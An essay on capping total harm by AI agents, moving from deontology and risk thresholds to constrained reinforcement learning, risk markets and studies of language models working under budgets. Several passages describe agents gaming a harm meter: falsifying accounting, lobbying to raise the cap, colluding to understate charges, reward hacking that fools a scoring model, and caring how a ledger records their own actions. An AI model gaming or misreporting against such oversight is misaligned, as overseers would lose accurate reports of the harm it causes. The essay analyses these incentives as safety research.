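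## Is a cap on total harm still a moral constraint?

A company with a daily budget of 240 minutes of the archive's time may use all of it, but a moral rule such as "do not kill" gives nobody an allowance. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished a side constraint, which forbids each agent to violate anyone's rights, from a "utilitarianism of rights", which makes it a goal to have as few violations as possible, whoever commits them. The two conflict when one violation would prevent several. If a sheriff could stop a mob from killing five innocent people by hanging one innocent person, the goal would require the hanging and the side constraint would forbid it.

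A cap on total harm is only partly like a side constraint. It is as firm as one, because no benefit justifies going over it. But it applies to a sum, so harms of equal size count the same, and any total below the cap is acceptable.

### Why not do one wrong to prevent five?

Philosophers call theories with side constraints deontological. Critics find it odd that a theory that treats killing as so terrible should forbid a killing that would minimize the number of people killed. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum, 2017) traces the name for this problem, the "paradox of deontology", to a 1991 paper by Christopher McMahon and credits Samuel Scheffler with the best-known argument.

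Nozick, quoted in Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (2022), answers that constraints "reflect the fact of our separate existences". The person the sheriff hangs gets nothing that makes up for being hanged, even if five others live. Tenenbaum answers that the puzzle comes from misreading the rule. If "do not kill" meant "prevent situations in which someone has been killed", it would be strange to care who did the killing, or when. Tenenbaum reads the rule as forbidding certain acts, not as setting a quantity to reduce.

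The same puzzle can arise within one person's life. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney imagines someone who can avoid telling five lies only by telling one equally bad lie now. Tarsney thinks a deontologist should still refuse to tell the one lie. Nozick's answer helps less if all the lies would be told to the same person, who would be better off hearing one than five.

A budget over time encourages an AI system to commit one wrong now to avoid several later, because it adds today's wrongs and next month's into one total. Suppose an AI agent is negotiating a lease and expects to tell five lies if the talks continue, but could end them now with one lie.

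| Rule | Verdict on the lie now |
|---|---|
| Side constraint against lying | Forbids it |
| Goal of minimising lies | Requires it |
| Ledger with room for three lies | Allows it |
| Plan limited to three lies in total | Requires it |

The ledger check applies only to the next lie, which fits within the cap. But an agent may instead have to keep its whole plan under three lies. If it takes as given that it will tell the five later lies unless it lies now, the only plan within the cap starts with a lie.

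A budget of three lies is a bad idea because it gives permission to lie three times. The same goes for anything that is wrong even once. Budgets make more sense for things like staff time and small risks, where some amount is acceptable. Even then, unused budget can't excuse every way of using it. Tenenbaum describes a truck driver who could save time by crossing farmland where children often play and are too short for the driver to see. Taking the shortcut would be wrong even if the driver had taken no other risks all year.

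### Two skiers

Risk makes even the strictest rule hard to apply without numbers. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute prohibition to an act that might violate it. If any chance of a violation rules the act out, people can do almost nothing, since almost any act might break some forgotten promise. If only certainty rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is to apply the prohibition once the chance of a violation reaches some threshold.

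Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) argues that thresholds lead to contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out their example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier. The marksman's moral theory requires killing a skier who means to cause the avalanche, but absolutely forbids killing one who would cause it by accident. Nobody can tell whether either skier means to cause an avalanche.

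Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and each skier independently has an 8 percent chance of being innocent. The argument then has four premises:

1. The prohibition applies only when the chance of killing an innocent skier is above 10 percent.
2. For each skier the chance is 8 percent, so the marksman may shoot either one, whether or not the other is shot.
3. The chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 2 × 0.08 − 0.08², or 15.4 percent, so the marksman may not shoot both.
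4. If people may do one thing whether or not they do another, and the other whether or not they do the first, they may do both.

These can't all be true. The words "whether or not" matter in the last premise. In Huemer's example, an expert can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but it explodes if she cuts both. Each cut is fine only if she doesn't make the other, so we can't say of either that it is fine whether or not she makes the other.

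A defender of thresholds might drop the third premise and judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith reply by imagining a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. That shot is a single act with a 15.4 percent risk, so the threshold forbids it. The defender would then have to permit shooting both skiers with two bullets but forbid it with one, which is hard to believe.

### What a cumulative cap fixes, and what it costs

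If we cap the marksman's total risk at 10 percent, we reject the second premise and the contradiction disappears. The first shot uses 8 percentage points and leaves 2, so the marksman may not take the second shot. The number of bullets no longer matters, because killing both skiers would use 16 points whether it takes one bullet or two.

The drawback is that the second group of ten people dies, even though the evidence against their skier is just as strong as the evidence against the other skier. Which group dies depends on which skier the marksman shoots first. If the marksman had already used 8 points on another mountain last winter, both groups would die.

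Giving the points back whenever a skier turns out to be guilty would avoid this, but the cap would no longer limit total risk. The marksman could keep taking 8 percent risks until one killed an innocent person, and the chance of that happening within nine shots would be 53 percent.

Huemer thinks a cap on total risk becomes absurd once there are many acts. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below one in 10,000, which is far stricter than any real court, a 10 percent cap on the total risk of punishing an innocent person would still make them stop after about 1,000 convictions. If the cap applies to each juror separately, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. Under a 5 percent cap, a juror who once convicted a defendant with a 4 percent chance of innocence would now need 99 percent confidence to convict, while a new juror would need only 95 percent.

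This objection is strong when the acts are unrelated, but many of the harms that budgets are meant to limit are more like the bomb. If the archive can handle sixty emails a week, the sixty-first does damage that the first did not, because sixty came before it. A rule that counts the earlier emails therefore reflects a real difference in what the next one does. Jackson and Smith's argument doesn't apply to such a rule, because it isn't true that sending the sixty-first email is acceptable "whether or not" the others have gone out.

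For independent risks, a cap needs another defence. One possible defence is that a fleet of agents is more like a public institution than a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. A published cap could be one of the terms of such a system. An agent whose action the ledger blocks would then be like a fisher who has to stop because the fishing fleet has reached its limit on whale deaths. The agent has done nothing worse than the others, but the rule is fair to everybody in advance.

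This defence supports a limit on the expected number of harms per year better than a limit on the chance of any harm ever occurring. As the encyclopedia notes, any large criminal justice system is almost certain to imprison some innocent people, so a fixed limit on the chance of ever imprisoning one would require closing the courts.

### One account for each person affected

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by applying them to each person separately. They think constraints protect individuals, each of whom has a separate complaint, rather than people in aggregate. The marksman must therefore keep the risk of wronging each skier below 10 percent. That risk is 8 percent for each skier, so the marksman may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

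This suggests giving an impact budget a separate account for each person affected, instead of one for the whole world. That fits Nozick's reason for having constraints, since keeping one person safe can't offset harm to another. It also handles the flood of emails fairly well, as long as an organization can hold an account, because the archive's account would work like a tally that the archive keeps itself.

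Huemer objects that two risks to the same person can each be below the threshold but exceed it together. A running account handles this by adding the risks up. Whether the next act is permissible then depends on the past again, but only on what has already happened to that person, much as a doctor considers a patient's earlier X-rays before ordering another. This seems much easier to accept than the marksman's case.

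Spreading harm across many people is a worse problem. Suppose each person's account allows a one in 10,000 risk of death. A fleet that exposes each of ten million people to a one in 100,000 risk would use a tenth of every account and kill about 100 people.

Huemer gives a more extreme example, with a threshold of 10 percent. A soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Shooting the brother puts one person over the threshold, while destroying a random city exposes each civilian to only a 10 percent risk, so the rule favours destroying the city. Personal accounts therefore need a cap on the total as well. That cap can't rest on any one person's complaint, because nobody's account is over its limit.

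It is also unclear whether benefits to a person should offset risks to the same person. In Kowalczyk's example, three people are in suitcases, and nobody knows who is in which. A runaway trolley will kill the two people on the track unless somebody topples the third suitcase from a footbridge into its path. Toppling it lowers each person's chance of death from two thirds to one third, so a budget that tracks net risk would count nothing against the cap.

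Kowalczyk then changes the timing so that somebody has to push a rusty lever from noon until 1:15 to topple the suitcase, and everybody peeks out at one o'clock. At that point, the person on the footbridge is certain to die if the pushing continues and safe if it stops, so the same accounts forbid continuing. An agent that follows them will push for an hour and then stop. The two people on the track still die, and the third is traumatised with no benefit to anyone.

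If the agent instead sticks to the judgement it made at noon, what it may do at one o'clock depends on what people knew earlier. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* includes the objection to this kind of view that, if the past matters, it's unclear whether all of it does and, if not, how much. A budget covers a fixed period, such as a day or a year, but the choice of period is practical and has little moral basis. Accounts that give no credit for benefits avoid the reversal, but they would also forbid toppling the suitcase in the original case, where doing so is in everybody's interest.

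### Do separate choices have a total?

Tarsney defends thresholds with a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The two are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

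Suppose you have tickets to a big game, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. You would enjoy the game more. If keeping a promise is better than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any lack of it, painting dominates the game only if the chance that you promised is at least 50 percent. This gives the threshold a loose basis in rational choice. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't be relaxed about a 49 percent chance of punishing an innocent person, and thinks other principles could add stricter limits.

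Tarsney responds to the skiers case by proposing that deontological theories judge only single choices. On this view, the combined risk of a sequence of choices isn't assessed, so the marksman may shoot both skiers if each shot is acceptable on its own. Shooting both with one bullet can still involve two choices, because the marksman could have spared either skier. But if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and its full risk counts. Tarsney admits that this result is very counterintuitive.

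On this view, the total that an impact budget limits has no moral importance. The view also has an awkward consequence for AI developers. Suppose a fleet will take a million independent actions, each with a one in a million chance of killing somebody. A developer who can only release the fleet or keep it switched off makes one choice, and releasing it carries a 63 percent chance of at least one death, which is over Tarsney's threshold. A developer who can approve or block each action makes a million choices, each with a risk far below the threshold. Being able to control each action would therefore remove the moral reason to limit the fleet's total risk, even though it makes that total easier to limit.

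### Can benefits buy more budget?

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a wrong that is certain to occur has weight *W*, a chance *p* of committing it has weight *pW*, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 1,000 people. An 8 percent risk then weighs as much as 80 lives, so the marksman shouldn't shoot to save ten. At a risk of 0.5 percent, the weight is five lives, and the marksman should shoot both skiers, with any number of bullets. This removes the cap, because total harm can grow without limit as long as the benefit outweighs the harm each time.

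*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) defends firmer priorities. It considers theories on which no amount of trivial pleasure justifies sacrificing a life. One way to extend these theories to risk is to rank options by expected wrongdoing and use benefits only to break ties. A budget would then have no effect, because the agent would always choose the action that used the least of it, even when the whole budget remained.

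According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee-Stronach avoids this extreme by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. A ledger would have to add up the risks before applying such a cutoff to the total. Otherwise it would fail as value at risk did for the archive's attachments.

Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* examines rules that judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. It proves that no such rule can do all of the following: give a verdict on every act, forbid some acts that might turn out to be innocent, allow some that might turn out to be wrong, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. A cumulative cap avoids this result because its verdicts also depend on the agent's past.

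He also proves that such rules can't always favour the less wrongful of two acts, because they treat everything above the limit as equally forbidden. A spent budget has the same flaw. If an agent driving a car has no budget left and must choose between a swerve that would use one unit and a crash that would use fifty, both are forbidden. The budget therefore needs a further rule for these cases, such as choosing the option that would use the fewest units.

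One approach that passes Lee-Stronach's tests limits how much good can count. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100 units, no matter how many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never justified, but one with up to a 10 percent risk of doing so can be.

If the ceiling covers everything an agent ever does, the theory implies a cumulative cap on risk. An act that adds *g* units of good is worth a risk *p* of killing only if 1,000*p* is less than *g*. The gains can't add up to more than 100, so the risks can't add up to more than 10 percent. But the allowance also shrinks as the agent does good. Once it has saved enough people to reach 99 units, it may take no more than a 0.1 percent risk of killing, however many more people it could save. The theory therefore makes present choices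 depend on unrelated past ones, just as an explicit cap does. Applying the ceiling to each act separately would remove both this dependence and the cumulative cap.

Lee-Stronach justifies the ceiling by arguing that the moral value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If somebody tortures a child to make a city happy, the happiness may count for little or nothing in favour of what they did. This suggests that a harm budget shouldn't count benefits, so that an agent can't gain room for more harm by being useful. The reasoning seems right for serious wrongs, but it is much less convincing when the harm is taking up ten minutes of an archivist's time, which doesn't cancel the value of a good deed.

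### What should count as a charge?

Every action also has distant effects, which are harder to identify than the harms discussed so far. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use these effects to argue against ordinary deontology in *The Paralysis Argument*. Driving to a shop slightly delays other people, which can change when some of them conceive a child. A difference of milliseconds can mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person affects others, who affect others in turn. Over the centuries, one such trip may cause thousands of fatal accidents and prevent about as many.

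Most deontologists think the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. On this view, the deaths the driver prevents don't make up for the deaths the driver causes, so the driver should stay at home. The same reasoning applies to almost any other activity, so people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to argue against the usual asymmetry between harm and benefit. They think deontologists can best avoid this conclusion by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

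An impact budget that counts every harm without subtracting benefits has the same problem. If a single email will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others, all 1,000 deaths it causes count against the budget, so sending it would exceed any reasonable limit. D'Alessandro makes a similar point about AI safety in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Every action can be expected to contribute to some harm eventually, so a safe AI has to be one that avoids undue harm rather than all harm.

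Ignoring every effect below some fixed probability isn't a good solution. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button whose chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore. If you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. Ignoring harms that pass through other people's choices doesn't work either, because supplying a brutal dictator then wouldn't count against an arms dealer's budget.

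A better rule is to charge an action for a risk only if the evidence indicates that the action increases it. The trip for milk is as likely to prevent any particular death as to cause it, so its distant effects add no charge. An attachment that might crash the archive's software makes losing the catalogue more likely, so it does add a charge. MacAskill and Mogensen consider and reject a related defence of everyday acts, which is that nobody can expect to be worse off because of them. This approach may not work as a theory of wrongdoing, but a budget only needs charges that distinguish dangerous actions from ordinary ones.

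The rule works only when the evidence is evenly balanced, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hilary Greaves's distinction between "simple" cluelessness, where there is no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, and "complex" cluelessness, where there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. Releasing a tool that speeds up both vaccine research and weapons research is a complex case. Charging zero would mean assuming that the two effects cancel, so somebody has to judge what to charge, and careful people might reach very different answers.

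### Ten minutes for a life

Suppose it is three in the afternoon and the archive's 240 minutes have been used up. A child is in hospital with poisoning after playing on an old factory site, and the doctors need to know which chemicals the factory stored. The archive has the records. Answering one more email would take an archivist ten minutes and would probably save the child's life.

If the cap is absolute, the agent doesn't send the email, and the child may die because 24 strangers had asked about family history that morning. That can't be right, because no side constraint forbids writing to a public inbox, and the priorities that Lee-Stronach defends put a life above any number of small inconveniences. Keeping a separate account for each affected party doesn't help, because the archive's account is the one that is already full.

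Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* can help explain what has gone wrong. It discusses whether to save one person's life or spare many people a headache. Anyone with a headache would have a duty to put up with it if that saved a stranger's life, so none of them has a claim that competes with the stranger's, however many of them there are. By the same test, the archivist has no claim to those ten minutes. Lazar's cases are about whom to help, and causing a harm usually needs more justification than failing to prevent one. But it's hard to see how that could change the conclusion when the harm is this slight.

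The exception has to depend on how likely the email is to save a life. Lazar accepts that if the chance of death is low enough, one should prevent the many headaches instead of the risk of death. If 4,000 agents each cited a one in ten million chance of saving someone, and the ledger let every email through, the archive would lose 667 hours for a 0.04 percent chance of saving anyone. The ledger has to total these small probabilities too, or the exception would again let through thousands of emails.

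The simplest arrangement is to ask the archivist, since the cap exists to protect the archive, and the archive's staff can waive it. An agent shouldn't be able to waive the cap alone, because it could then do so whenever the cap got in its way. The ledger should still record the extra ten minutes, bringing the day's total to 250. Tomorrow's budget can stay at 240, because the staff will have a new day's time to give. If the harm were lasting, the excess would have to be subtracted from the budget left for later.

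## Does obeying a budget turn an AI into an optimiser of it?

A cap on total harm makes an AI system choose between harms, which a limit on single actions never does. Suppose an agent could do three tasks, each of which has some value to its user and does some harm to other people.

| Task | Value | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 |
| B | 50 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 5 |

A per-action gate that allows up to 6 units of harm lets the agent do all three, for a value of 150 and a harm of 16. Suppose instead that total harm is capped at 10. If the agent does A, only 4 units remain and neither of the other tasks fits. An agent that wants the most value therefore drops A, its most valuable task, and does B and C for 90. With a cap of 11, it would do A and B for 110. The budget's shadow price, meaning the extra value the agent could obtain with one more unit of budget, is therefore 20.

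| Cap | Best plan | Value | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | B and C | 90 | 20 |
| 11 | A and B | 110 | 0 |
| 15 | A and B | 110 | 40 |

Under the cap, the agent has to rank the three harms by how much value each produces per unit of harm, a comparison it had no reason to make under the per-action gate.

It also has a reason to use up the allowance. An agent that didn't plan around the budget might start with the most valuable task, A, and then have B and C refused. It would produce a value of 60 and a harm of 6, while the agent that plans ahead produces a value of 90 and a harm of 10. Both stay within the cap, but planning raises the harm by two thirds. This is a small example of Turner's observation that a more capable agent can get more out of the same budget.

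The agent also gains from influencing how harm is measured. If the ledger charged 5 for A instead of 6, A and B would both fit under the cap of 10, and the agent would gain 20. It would gain the same 20 by finding a way to do A that actually causes only 5 units of harm. The cap rewards honest improvement and false accounting equally, so which one the agent pursues depends on which is easier. The agent would also gain 20 by persuading someone to raise the cap by one unit.

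An AI system's measured harm can be lower than its actual harm even when nobody intends it. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes training a model that answers questions about images under two caps, one on useful help with harmful requests and one on refusals of harmless requests. The caps apply to rates estimated by a scoring model, so training can satisfy them with answers that the scorer wrongly rates as safe. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models in small text-based worlds earned high scores on the reward they could observe while failing safety objectives hidden from them, even though they hadn't been trained on those tasks. The tests didn't involve budgets, but a harm meter is also an imperfect measure of what its designers want.

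### From a cap to a price

The three tasks are a simple case of a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the two together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The constrained version adds a second total, here harm, and caps its expected value. If *V*(π) is the expected reward from policy π, *H*(π) is its expected harm and *d* is the cap, the problem is to

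maximize *V*(π) subject to *H*(π) ≤ *d*

The usual way to solve this is to replace the cap with a price *λ* on harm. The result is called the Lagrangian:

*L*(π, *λ*) = *V*(π) − *λ*(*H*(π) − *d*)

A policy within the cap has *H*(π) no greater than *d*, so the last term can only add to its score. The highest possible *L* is therefore never below the best reward under the cap, whatever the price. The planner looks for the price that makes this upper bound as low as possible. If the lowest bound equals the best reward under the cap, there is no "duality gap", and the best policy under the cap also maximizes

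*V*(π) − *λH*(π)

at that price. In other words, it is also a best policy for an agent with no cap that simply trades harm against reward at a fixed rate.

*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that, under suitable conditions, the duality gap is zero when the states can be listed, even if the list is infinite. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved the same for problems that give less weight to later rewards, provided rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within the cap. It also showed that the gap stays small for neural networks that can closely approximate any policy.

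The proof works because policies can be blended. If one policy has a value of 50 and a harm of 5, and another has 110 and 11, some third policy has the averages, 80 and 8. So if we plot the best value against the cap, each extra unit of budget adds no more value than the one before. A straight line can then touch the curve at the chosen cap without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the penalty per unit of harm.

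Suppose the cap of 10 applies only to the average over many runs. The agent can then do A and B in five runs out of six, and B alone in the sixth. Its average harm is exactly 10 and its average value is 100, compared with 90 for B and C. This policy maximises value minus 10 for each unit of harm. By that measure A and B each score 0 and C scores −10, so the agent never does C, and it causes 11 units of harm in most runs.

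A per-unit penalty isn't always enough to keep an agent within the cap. At a penalty of 10 per unit, doing both A and B scores the same as doing neither, so an agent guided only by the penalty might do both every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them. If one region gives more reward, the agent never goes to the other. The only weights that allow the right division of time give every place the same reward, and then every other division scores just as well.

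Their solution is to keep adjusting the reward while the agent works. The reward for being in a region rises if the agent has neglected it and falls if the agent has stayed too long. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. For a harm budget, the penalty for harm would rise after a period with too much of it.

Developers have used the same mathematics on language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model to be as helpful as possible under a cap on expected harm, and adjusts the size of the penalty for harm during training. In this case, the cap is part of what training optimises.

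### A market for risk

Several agents can share a budget by buying risk at a common price. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) describes two uncrewed aircraft fighting a forest fire, a water tanker and a reconnaissance plane. The mission fails if either is lost, and the chance of this must stay below 0.1 percent. Both work better when they fly low, but the tanker gains more, so the best plan lets the tanker take most of the risk.

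No central planner has to know how each aircraft works. The software announces a price *p*, and each aircraft chooses the risk *Δ* that minimizes its own cost plus *pΔ*. The price goes up if the total risk they choose is over the budget, and down if it is under. For example, suppose the budget is 0.1 percent, and flying with a risk of *Δ* percent costs the tanker 4/*Δ* and the reconnaissance plane 1/*Δ*. At a price of 400, they choose 0.1 and 0.05 percent, which is over the budget. At 900, they choose about 0.067 and 0.033 percent, which uses the budget exactly.

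In simulations with eight agents, this method took about 38 seconds, compared with 319 for a single central planner. Ono and Williams measured only computing time, so the simulations don't show how well such a market limits real harm.

The penalty for failure has to be the right size, though. An arbitrary one can't guarantee any particular limit on the probability of failure, according to a Tech Briefs summary of related work by Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA.

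Wang proves a similar theorem for agents that pass authority to helpers. The theorem sets one price for risk and another for computing. Each agent picks the option with the highest value, including the expected value of its helpers' work, after subtracting the charges for both. Under certain conditions, a threshold determines how many helpers an agent starts. If the first helper adds 9 units of value per unit of risk, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 1, an agent facing a risk price of 3 starts three. When the budget shrinks, the price rises or stays the same, and agents drop the least valuable helpers first. These prices keep the total within budget only on average, and Wang's governor enforces the limit in every run.

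Under both theorems, risk goes where each unit yields the most benefit. That is efficient if one unit of risk is as acceptable as another. But if flying low saves the most time over a village, the villagers bear most of the risk, because the formula includes only total risk. Giving every unit of risk the same weight makes concrete the moral objection to a single account for everyone.

### Where the equivalence stops

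A cap that must hold in every run can require a plan that no fixed price would produce. Under a strict cap of 10, the agent does B and C. A price would make that plan better than A and B only if it were above 20, because one unit of harm would have to outweigh 20 units of value. But at any price above 8, C isn't worth doing. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap can also return when the planner is unsure how the world works and has to allow for the worst case.

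A strict cap can be written as an objective. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and sets an infinite penalty for exceeding it, approximated by a large finite one. Ordinary learning methods then work, and the best policy depends on how much budget is left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) instead adds the number of damaging events still allowed, and an agent with none left must avoid every unsafe step. A strict cap therefore ties a maximizing agent's plans more closely to its budget than an average cap does, because under an average cap the agent can be given a fixed penalty per unit used and ignore how much is left.

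The equivalence also fails if the agent doesn't know about the cap. It chooses as it would without one, and the ledger blocks any action that would exceed the budget. But an agent trained with the ledger in place can learn about the budget indirectly, because plans that get blocked earn less reward and training favours plans that don't.

Finally, the theorems are about agents that maximize. A language model with an instruction to stay within budget may do nothing of the kind.

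### What language models do with a budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having small open models repair faulty programs. The main test used 136 programs, with four attempts at each, and a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two tries. In one group, the researchers added an unrelated sentence to the prompt, to separate the effect of announcing the budget from the effect of adding any sentence.

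| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced without notice | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 |

These agents neither obeyed the token budget voluntarily nor planned around it. Agents that knew about the budget used six times as many tokens as it allowed when nothing enforced it. Knowing about it didn't help when software enforced it either. An unrelated sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 points over silent enforcement, more than the 4.4 points that announcing the budget seemed to add. Updates on the remaining budget at every turn also made no useful difference.

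Larger models also plan badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed five models' own recorded work to them and asked at each step how much more budget they would need to finish. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated in all four test environments. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. In one environment, a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space, the amount they actually still needed fell within their estimated range only 17 to 50 percent of the time.

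In Wu, Gong and colleagues' *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), every action has a price, such as 18 units for a local search, 260 for deep research and 520 for calling a human. When the budget rose from too little for the necessary research to more than enough, GPT-5.4 went from escalating in none of the tasks to 3 percent of them. Other models overspent on questions that a cheap search could answer. Sonnet exceeded the budget on these 74 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99 percent.

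*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did find that models use a larger allowance when they can see it. Its research agents could make up to 100 searches per question. Without a display of the remaining budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 14 searches and answered 12.6 percent of the questions in a hard test correctly. With the display, it answered 14.6 percent correctly and kept improving as the budget grew, whereas the ordinary agent levelled off. But the display came with advice on how to use the budget, including an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. That advice may explain part of the difference from the program-repair test, and the models and tasks differed too.

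So current evidence gives little support to the fear that any language model with a budget becomes skilled at optimising it. However, most of these models are no longer the best available, and their weakness comes partly from their training. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether a task was still achievable, its accuracy rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. These budgets also covered resources such as tokens and tool calls, and agents might treat a budget for harm differently.

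### Saving budget for later

A budget that lasts beyond one episode gives the agent a reason to care about later episodes. Suppose the agent can do task A on Monday and tasks B and C on Tuesday, with a total budget of 10 units of harm for the two days. A is worth 60 and uses 6 units, which leaves too few for either B or C. B and C together are worth 90 and fit within the budget. If the agent considers only Monday, it does A. To reach 90, it has to give up A for the sake of work that another copy may do on Tuesday.

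Some designs try to make an agent care only about its present task. Such an agent gains nothing from avoiding a shutdown after the task ends, or from behaving well now to get more freedom later. Turner relied on this when he argued that an agent wouldn't hold back to earn a larger budget. But an agent that has to save budget for later tasks cares how much it will have left. It then has reasons to influence how the ledger records its actions, how much other copies spend, and whether a replacement model inherits its remaining budget.

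A planner outside the agent can save the budget for Tuesday instead. Doing A on Monday uses 6 units and reduces the value available to Tuesday's agent by 90, or 15 per unit. If the ledger deducts 15 from the Monday agent's score for each unit used, A scores 60 − 90 = −30, and the agent skips it without considering Tuesday. The planner could also give Monday's agent no budget and Tuesday's agent all ten units. Both methods depend on a forecast that B and C will arrive. If they never do, the budget goes unused and the chance to do A is gone.

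The changing penalty weight that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use needs no such forecast, because it responds to what has already happened. They also train the agent separately for each weight, as though that weight would never change, so the agent has no reason to behave well today to get a lower weight tomorrow. By contrast, the method of Sootla and colleagues teaches an agent how its actions reduce the budget it will have left. That is reasonable within one episode, but if the budget covered a year, training would encourage the agent to plan for the whole year.

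A changing penalty guarantees that harm stays within the cap only on average over the long run, so harm can exceed the cap before the penalty rises enough to prevent it. It therefore suits limits on staff time much better than limits on deleted records.

### Ways to weaken the incentive

The most basic remedy is to keep the meter outside the agent, so that the agent can obey the budget without having it as a goal. This worked in Heng's experiment, where only a gate kept every team within its limit. But a gate accepts actions in the order they arrive. With a cap of 10, the agent gets 60 if A comes first and 90 if B or C does. The average over all possible orders is 80, a ninth less than the 90 it could get by planning.

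An external gate also involves a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a larger risk budget made the agents more useful by letting more harmless steps through, but it let through more high-risk steps too. If the agent describes its own actions, it can still lower the amount charged against its budget, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's colluding agents did.

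Splitting the budget into many small caps reduces what the agent can trade. Suppose actions A, B and C each affect a different person, and each person has a cap of 5. If only A's impact exceeds 5, the agent may do B and C but not A, however valuable A becomes.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model can satisfy a cap on average harm while still giving unsafe answers. Suppose a model gives two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a cap of zero despite the unsafe answer. In one experiment, a model met the average cap while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under that cap made it no safer. Training that penalized each unsafe answer, with no credit for very safe ones, reduced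 the number of unsafe answers. The paper reports no loss of helpfulness.

Small caps waste budget, however. If one person's cap is full and another's is untouched, the agent can't use the spare room, even for something both would welcome. Splitting the budget limits how far harm can move, but each cap that limits the agent has its own shadow price, so a maximising agent still gains by moving harm to accounts with room.

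A designer can also let unused budget expire at the end of each episode. The agent then can't save any budget, so it loses this reason to care about later episodes. If Monday and Tuesday each had 5 units, the agent couldn't do A and could do only one of B and C on Tuesday, so the best total would fall from 90 to 50. Expiry also encourages the agent to use up its budget at the last minute. With 5 units left and an hour to go, a maximizing agent would cause 5 units of harm for a task worth 1, since any unused units would soon expire. A small fixed penalty on every unit would prevent this. With a penalty of 1 per unit, that task scores −4. Turner's attainable utility preservation already includes such a penalty.

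Hiding the balance makes it harder for an agent to fill its allowance or time its actions. Doing so would barely reduce performance for the models that Nabi and colleagues tested, but it would lower accuracy by one to three percentage points for those that Liu and colleagues tested. The loss may be greater for agents that plan well. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that a learning agent often needs access to its remaining safety budget, even when the cap applies only on average. An agent with a hidden balance can't reserve part of its allowance for an emergency, and it will probably make more requests that must be refused. Heng's teams, for example, ran far fewer commands when they could see a count.

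The remaining budget is also hard to keep secret. If the ledger refuses an action with a charge of 6 and then accepts one with a charge of 5, the agent can infer that it had at least 5 units left but fewer than 6. The ledger could add randomness to its refusals, but it would then block some actions that fit the budget.

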